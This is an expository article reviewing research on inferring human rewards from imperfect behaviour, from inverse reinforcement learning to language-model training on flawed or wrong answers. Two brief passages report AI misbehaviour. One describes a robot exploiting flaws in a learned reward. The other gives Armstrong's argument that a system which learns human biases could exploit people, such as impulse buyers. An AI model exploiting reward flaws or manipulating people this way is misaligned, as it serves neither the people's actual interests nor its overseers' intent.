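A learner can measure β directly if it sometimes knows what a person is trying to do. Suppose somebody plays a game in which one option is worth 2 points more than the other, and she picks the better option 88% of the time. Her β is 1. If she later picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, the learner can infer that tea is worth 1 game point more to her than coffee. This removes the ambiguity of both scale and sign, as long as she chooses drinks as carefully as she played the game.

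Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this idea with simulated people in grid worlds. They fitted a separate β for demonstrations, for comparisons between two trajectories and for emergency stops, because some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others. They fitted each β to five responses for each of four known reward functions. The learner then used five more responses to infer an unknown reward function from 1,000 candidates. When the simulated feedback was very noisy, the learner did much better with the fitted β than with the common default of 1, and about as well as with the true β.

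They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option worth 2 less than the alternative, and the learner compares the true reward function with one that swaps the two values. With a β of 1, the slip favours the wrong function by about 7 to 1, which later choices can easily correct. With a β of 5, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. When people make no mistakes, a low β only makes the learner slower to become confident.

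Underestimating β can still cause problems when the learner chooses which kind of feedback to request, because it may choose the wrong one. In the error-free simulation by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best feedback to request at the start. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on β. Comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when a person is unreliable, even if she is equally unreliable at both. A very noisy demonstration is close to a random pick from a huge set of trajectories, most of which reveal little about the learner's question. For a comparison, the learner can choose two trajectories that differ in exactly the way it needs.

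Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared too much about the best moment, although the Boltzmann formula describes neither bias. It didn't help with optimists, because the β that best described them changed a lot from one reward function to the next, so a value fitted on the practice tasks didn't carry over. With extreme short-sightedness, the fitted β did carry over, but almost every reward function explained the behaviour equally well.

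In a small study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. The fitted β helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls made difficult, but made little difference to comparisons, which people found easy. It helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. But the participants were pursuing goals the researchers had given them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get someone to adopt a practice goal, and a person who finds the practice dull may be less careful than usual.

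### Learning how a person plans

A single number for competence can't describe somebody who gives in to temptation or misjudges risks. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the person's whole planning process, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. The network's layers are modeled on the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation, but training can change them to fit someone who plans badly.

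They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 tasks. They fitted the planner to these tasks, then kept it fixed while inferring the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, they provided no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They first trained the planner to copy an optimal one, then adjusted it and the rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks.

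The tests used twelve kinds of simulated people in random mazes. They included optimal planners, short-sighted ones, overconfident ones and people who gave in to temptation, with and without Boltzmann noise. The first three columns give the percentage of the maximum reward that a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward function. The last column gives the percentage of an optimal person's actions that the learner predicted after the researchers moved the walls.

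| Method | All twelve, average | Optimal person | Noisy person who gives in to temptation | Optimal person's actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 59.8 |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 98.5 | 62.0 |
| Start from optimal planner, then learn both | 86.4 | 88.5 | 75.8 | 63.6 |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |

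The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. The learner that made no assumption about how well people plan predicted their actions better than any other method, but the reward functions it inferred were nearly worthless. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a learner has correctly inferred what someone wants.

Learning the planner reduces accuracy because the neural network plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning program, the robot earned 98.1% of the maximum reward for the optimal person. They concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning, because the exact program did much worse for some people who didn't plan as it assumed. It averaged only 71.9% over all twelve people and scored 8.7% for an otherwise optimal person with Boltzmann noise.

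Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but it also leads the learner to treat common, serious mistakes as preferences. A weaker assumption is that people choose well in some tasks. Suppose the tea carrier goes round the rug on quiet days and crosses it when the phone is ringing. A learner that assumes she chooses well on quiet days will interpret the crossing as a mistake, while one that assumes the phone makes her concentrate will interpret the detour as the mistake. Her behaviour can't show which assumption is right, so someone has to decide which tasks she does well.

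Even with a perfect model of the planner, potential shaping would still leave the reward ambiguous. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity shrinks to a single added constant if the reward depends only on the state and the available actions lead to sufficiently different states.

### From behaviour straight to reward

The learner can also infer rewards without modelling the person's planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so it can predict the reward of any state from a person's behaviour. The behaviour need not be an attempt at the task. If people in the training data always point to the left of what they want, the network can learn that the reward is to the right of where they point.

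In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrations were only reaching gestures towards the goal. On a scale where 1 means the object is at the goal and 0 means it is no closer than at the start, the robot averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored about zero. In an easier task, the demonstrator's hand drew a circle around the wrong place, and the robot still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 with the true reward.

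These results used 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states in each. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score on the easier task fell to 0.50, though it was 0.79 with 1,000 labels per task. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that if the labelled states missed places the robot might visit, the learned reward could have flaws that the robot exploited.

With unlimited data and a suitable network, the method provably finds the average reward function among people who behave as the new person does. It handles both scale and sign because the training data include the rewards. But if half of the people in the data who walk round rugs love rugs and half hate them, the method will predict a reward in between for everyone who walks round rugs. It also assumes that the new person expresses her wishes in the same way as the people in the training data. All the demonstrators in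 these experiments were programs whose goals the researchers had set.

Nobody has the true rewards for people's own values. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could label goals or preferences instead, or that a program could estimate rewards from speech and facial expressions. Labels, speech and facial expressions are also behaviour, so the learner needs some reason to trust them.

### Asking people

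A learner can ask for another demonstration. If the tea carrier crosses the rug, she may not mind stains, or she may not have been thinking about the rug. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a learner that asks people to demonstrate the task again while paying attention to particular features. The learner assumes that the reward function is the same both times, but gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. In the new demonstrations, the coefficient is high for the features the person was asked about and low for the rest.

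If she now goes round the rug, the learner can attribute the earlier crossing to inattention. This separates not caring from not noticing, which a single β can't do. But the learner sets β high because of the request, without measuring how well she carries it out. If she goes round only because the question made her think she ought to, the learner will overestimate how much she minds stains.

Asking people what they value is simpler, and a one-sentence answer could resolve the anti-rational case. The learner still has to assume that people answer sincerely and know what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements are unstable. The order of survey questions can change what people say they value. In a study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other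 side.

Despite this, Armstrong (2022) argues in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* that an AI system should learn from information labelled as preferences, instead of learning people's biases and then inferring their values from behaviour. One reason is that the system might mistake an irrational habit for a value. The other is that a system that has learned how people go wrong can exploit them without giving them anything they want. For example, a shop's recommendation program that can predict when customers buy on impulse can sell more without being able to predict what they will be glad to have bought.

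## Correct, flawed and failed answers in language-model training

Developers of language models often train on answers that have been judged for quality, which is close to what Armstrong recommends. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can treat an answer as a trajectory. The state is the text so far, each new token is an action, and a reward usually comes only when the answer is finished. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions between states are deterministic.

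People write some of the answers used in training, and the model writes others, which a grader marks correct or incorrect. All can serve as demonstrations, but only the answers people write are human behaviour.

Suppose Ann asks a model for a pasta recipe and it suggests one with garlic. The model's chance of suggesting garlic depends on its training and her request, but not on whether she secretly hates garlic. The recipe is equally probable under every reward function Ann might have, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the recipe is no evidence about her. If she then marks it as a failure, her mark is evidence. Say she would reject the recipe 80% of the time when she hates garlic and 20% of the time otherwise. Her rejection then quadruples the odds that she hates garlic. When the grader is a program that checks sums, any information about preferences comes from whoever decided what the program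 should check.

A model's answers reflect human values in a general way because the model learned from text that people wrote. The evidence about those values is in that text, so asking the model for more answers doesn't add to it. Human-written answers can also mislead, because someone paid to write them may be following a company's guidelines. A learner would then infer what those guidelines require, not what the writer values.

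### Fine-tuning as imitation

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that this is behavioural cloning. They also show that it minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's answers and the model's:

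average over the demonstrator's answers *y* of [log P(*y* | demonstrator) − log P(*y* | model)]

Training can't change the first term, so the model can reduce the divergence only by making the demonstrator's answers more probable. An earlier note, *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), makes the same argument. Matching someone's answers doesn't in itself produce a reward function, despite the note's title.

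The forward divergence heavily penalises a model for neglecting any answer the demonstrator writes, but penalises it less for giving answers she would rarely write. Suppose she gives each of two good answers 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. One model gives each good answer 30% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time. A second model gives the first good answer 98% of the time and each of the other two answers 1% of the time. The forward divergence is 0.42 for the first model and 1.58 for the second, so fine-tuning favours the first, even though it gives the bad answer 20 times as often as she does.

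The reverse divergence, which averages over the model's answers instead, is lower for the second model (0.63, against 0.90 for the first) because that model sticks to one good answer. A flexible enough model would avoid this dilemma by copying the demonstrator exactly, but it would also copy her 2% of bad answers.

### A reward function from demonstrated answers

Minimising the reverse divergence is harder because nobody knows the probability that the demonstrator would write a given answer. Sun and van der Schaar get round this in a method called Alignment from Demonstrations, which recasts the problem as IRL. They train a second program, a discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an answer came from the demonstrator and not the model. The reward for an answer is then

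*r* = log D − log(1 − D)

If the discriminator is perfect, *r* is the natural logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of writing the answer divided by the model's. An answer that the demonstrator is three times as likely to write as the model gets a reward of about 1.1.

A discriminator can tell two writers apart by their favourite verbs or their layout, which have little to do with quality. To reduce this problem, Sun and van der Schaar first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. These are much more alike than the demonstrations and the original model's answers. This method amounts to ranking the fine-tuned model above the original, so the learned reward can favour the demonstrator's bad habits, as with D-REX's automatic rankings.

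They tested the method on prompts from two collections, one about avoiding harm and one about being helpful. GPT-4, a larger language model, wrote about 25,600 demonstrations for the first and 42,700 for the second. They trained GPT-2 on the first task and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the second. After fine-tuning, each model wrote several answers to a prompt, and the learned reward function picked the best. GPT-4 then compared these choices with answers from the fine-tuned model alone and with answers picked by a reward function trained on preference comparisons.

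| Task | Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Fine-tuning alone | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Reward from preferences | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | Fine-tuning alone | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Reward from preferences | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The learned reward clearly improved on fine-tuning and did about as well as the reward learned from preferences. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so these figures mainly show that the method captured GPT-4's standards. Publicly available reward models gave similar results when they scored the answers, but no person wrote a demonstration or judged an answer for this comparison. The experiment also does not test flawed demonstrations, since Sun and van der Schaar assume the demonstrations are high quality.

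### Learning to answer without learning the reward

A question can have millions of correct answers that differ in approach or wording. A demonstrator shows only a few, and may choose them purely out of habit. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study what a learner can achieve from such demonstrations. Analyses of fine-tuning usually assume that the demonstrator's policy for choosing answers belongs to a small known set. Joshi, Li and colleagues instead assume that the true reward function belongs to a known finite set, and they let the demonstrator choose among good answers in any way.

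Suppose a teacher uses one of two marking rules. The strict rule accepts only correct answers that show their working, and the lenient rule accepts any correct answer. The demonstrator always shows her working, so both rules fit her answers. A learner that picks any rule consistent with the data might pick the lenient one and leave out the working on a new question. Showing the working every time would be safer, because both rules accept that.

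Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood, the principle behind fine-tuning, can fail in this way with any number of demonstrations. It can also fail when the learner assumes that the demonstrator chooses evenly among correct answers. Suppose one rule accepts answer A and nine others, while the true rule accepts A and ten answers that the first rule rejects. If the demonstrator always writes A, the first rule gives each demonstration a probability of 1/10 and the true rule only 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong rule, and a learner that chooses evenly among the answers that rule accepts will be right only one time in ten.

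Their own algorithm gives every candidate rule a weight of 1. For each question, it writes the answer that has the most total weight behind it. It then sees a correct demonstration, without finding out whether its own answer was also correct, and adjusts the weights:

- A rule that rejects the demonstrated answer gets a weight of zero.
- A rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own answer has its weight doubled.
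- A rule that accepts both keeps its weight.

The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so doubling adds no more weight than the algorithm removes. But the true rule's weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. With 1,024 candidates, it would equal the starting total after ten mistakes, so the learner can make at most ten.

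This bound applies when every demonstration is correct. For imperfect demonstrators, a gentler version of the algorithm reduces weights instead of setting them to zero. Let Δ be an upper limit on how much reward the demonstrator loses on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *m* demonstrations and |*R*| candidate reward functions, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by an amount of the order of

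√(Δ log|*R*| / *m*) + log|*R*| / *m*

If the demonstrator is optimal, the first term disappears and ten times as many demonstrations cut the possible shortfall to a tenth. Otherwise the first term eventually dominates, and the same reduction takes about a hundred times as many. With the theorem's exact constants, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, a learner needs about 3,100 demonstrations to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05 if the demonstrator is optimal, about 43,000 if Δ is 0.05, and about 750,000 if the demonstrator's quality is unknown and Δ has to be set to 1. These are worst-case figures, so a learner might often need far fewer.

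How well the learner is guaranteed to do also depends on how good the demonstrator is. With an optimal demonstrator, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible. But if the demonstrator gets 60% of answers right, the learner is guaranteed only to get nearly 60% right, even with unlimited demonstrations.

The theorem concerns task performance and doesn't guarantee that the learner finds out what the teacher wants. In the marking example, the learner performs perfectly by always showing its working, but it never learns whether the teacher would have accepted less. That would matter to someone who wanted the shortest acceptable answer. Joshi and colleagues say that the reward functions the learner uses along the way need not explain the demonstrator's behaviour, and that recovering the true one from demonstrations alone is impossible under their assumptions.

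The paper doesn't test the method on a language model. A direct implementation has to store a weight for every candidate, and the paper suggests treating each possible setting of a neural network's parameters as one candidate. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters would give 2 to the power of 32 billion candidates, and the limit on mistakes would be 32 billion.

### What Failure-Aware IRL calls a failure

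*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Failure-Aware IRL. Here a failure is a mistake by the learned reward function, rather than a person or robot failing at a task as in earlier research.

The researchers trained small language models of 135 to 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the original and detoxified versions of each model the same prompts and collected 20,000 pairs of outputs per model. Their method always treats the detoxified model's output as the preferred one, even though nobody compared the two. They aim to recover the reward function behind the detoxified model's training, so that auditors can see what a model has learned to pursue.

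Patel and colleagues add a correction that focuses on failures to an ordinary pairwise loss, such as the one in T-REX. In one version, a failure is a pair of outputs that the learned reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. In another, which also uses toxicity labels, a failure is an output whose reward conflicts with its label. The method either requires a larger gap between the rewards of the two outputs in a failed pair or penalizes mistakes on that pair more heavily. It starts with the most obvious failures and moves on to subtler ones.

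The paper proves that these stricter requirements shrink the set of possible reward functions, and concludes that the distance from the true reward function cannot increase. But the smaller set can exclude the true reward function, as can also happen when a suboptimality bound is too tight. For example, the detoxified model may by chance have written the more toxic output in some pairs. A reward function that ranks the other output higher is then correct, but the method counts this as a failure and pushes the reward function towards the wrong ranking.

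The results for the largest model, Pythia-410M, are consistent with this concern. AUC measures how well the learned reward separates preferred from rejected outputs (higher is better). STARC measures how far the learned reward is from the true reward after adjusting for scale (lower is better).

| Method | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Ordinary maximum-entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
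| Maximum-margin, failures from labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum-entropy, failures from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum-margin, failures from close or wrong rankings | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum-entropy, failures from close or wrong rankings | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The learned reward moved closer to the true one when the learner used toxicity labels to find failures. When it relied on its own rankings instead, it became better at telling the outputs apart, but its learned reward moved further from the true one. The article's text says that the version without labels had the lowest STARC distance from the true reward, but the reported numbers show the opposite. The neural network that learned both a planner and a reward from scratch also made better predictions while recovering the underlying reward less accurately.

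The method may still be useful for reducing toxicity. On 10,000 comments from a public toxicity dataset, the maximum-entropy version without labels was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. When the researchers used the learned rewards to train another small model, about 6% of its outputs were toxic. The figure was about 9% with a reward from ordinary IRL and 4% with the original classifier.

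Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to testing whether a learner recovers a reward function, because it uses the STARC distance to compare the learned reward with a known target. But that target is a toxicity classifier, so a perfect score would show that the learner had recovered the classifier's standards, which may differ from what people consider toxic.

### Finding the step where an answer went wrong

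In mathematics, a program can often grade an answer by comparing its final result with the correct one. This takes little effort, but the grade is crude because it ignores the steps. A solution can reach the right result despite an irrelevant or mistaken step, or reach the wrong one through an error in only the last line.

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied how much models learn from correct and incorrect solutions. They had larger models write new problems with solutions, then fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B. They tested the fine-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set.

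Correct solutions helped only up to a point. A fine-tuned DeepSeek model that trained on its own correct solutions did as well as it would have with twice as many of the larger models' problems and solutions. But as the researchers added more of its correct solutions for the same problems, performance levelled off, and on GSM8K it got worse. They suspected that the model was learning useless steps that happened to appear in correct solutions. To check, they inserted misleading steps into solutions that still reached the correct answer. Training on these made the model worse than it had been before it trained on its own solutions.

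Incorrect solutions helped correct this, but only when the researchers identified the faulty step. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones gave no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, because the model learned to avoid every step of a failed solution, including the good ones.

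To find the faulty step, Setlur and colleagues had the model complete the solution many times from each step and counted how often it reached the right result. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time after the first step, 75% after the second and 5% after the third and fourth. The third step is then the faulty one. The training pair contrasts a correct solution with the failed one cut off after its third step, so training doesn't penalize the fourth step, which may be a sensible continuation of a bad start.

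With this method, both models performed about as well as they would have with eight times as much data from the larger models. However, extra data of this kind reduced errors slowly. According to the trends the researchers fitted, eight times as much data would cut the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

The information about which step was faulty came from the checker, which graded many further attempts, and not from the failed solution itself. The study gives good evidence that failures can improve performance in mathematics, but it doesn't measure knowledge of anyone's values, because the reward was a correct final result, which the researchers had specified from the start.

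### Training only on wrong answers

A language model can improve by training only on its wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from MATH. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a checker scored correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1. One version of each model trained only on its correct answers, by making them more probable, and another trained only on its wrong answers, by making them less probable.

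The table shows how often the larger model solved a problem in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses both correct and wrong answers. AIME 2025 is a harder set of problems from a mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
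| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, with correct answers given a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on wrong answers improved single-attempt results almost as much as PPO on MATH and slightly more than PPO on AIME. Training only on correct answers made the model concentrate on a few ways of solving each problem, so it gained less from extra attempts and, with enough of them, did worse than the untrained model. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the differences with 256 attempts amount to a few problems and are weaker evidence.

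Zhu and colleagues show that penalising a wrong answer raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them. Suppose the model gives the next token a probability of 0.6 for "6", 0.3 for "7" and 0.1 for "2". It writes "6", and the checker marks the answer wrong. The penalty lowers the score of "6" in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It raises the score of "7" in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and that of "2" in proportion to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The wrong answer contains no information about which alternative is better, so "7" gains more than "2" only because the model already gave it a higher probability.

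Similarly, the learner that assumed only that a woman didn't want her cup on the floor had to rely on its starting probabilities. Penalising wrong answers should therefore work best when a model's existing beliefs are good. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that the method refines knowledge the model already has, and recommend their weighted version for models with strong starting knowledge, such as the Qwen models.

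The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, clearly has this knowledge, because it solves 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt when it reasons at length before answering. The researchers trained and tested it with that reasoning mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its score to 94.0%, while training on correct answers alone did not improve it.

These are again measures of task performance. The model learned to get more sums right, but not whether people want sums done or would prefer a short answer to a full explanation.

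### Where no checker exists

Models wrote the flawed answers in these experiments and in the arithmetic test by Kim and colleagues, where the demonstrators were simulated. So none of the results show how much a learner could infer from a flawed answer that a person wrote, which might be a good deal. For example, if someone writes a clumsy letter of apology and crosses out every sentence that blames the other person, her deletions are evidence about what she wants the letter to do, and a grade for the finished letter would not include that evidence.

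Zhu and colleagues count it as an advantage of automatic checkers that they remove the need for extensive human annotation. For the same reason, training with a checker brings in little new information about people. It also works only where somebody can specify a correct result in advance, which isn't possible for tasks such as writing a letter of apology. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, emphasise that aligning language models requires reward models built from human data. A failed answer can then help to reveal what people value, but only through people's judgements of it, and the learner has to allow for mistakes in those judgements too.
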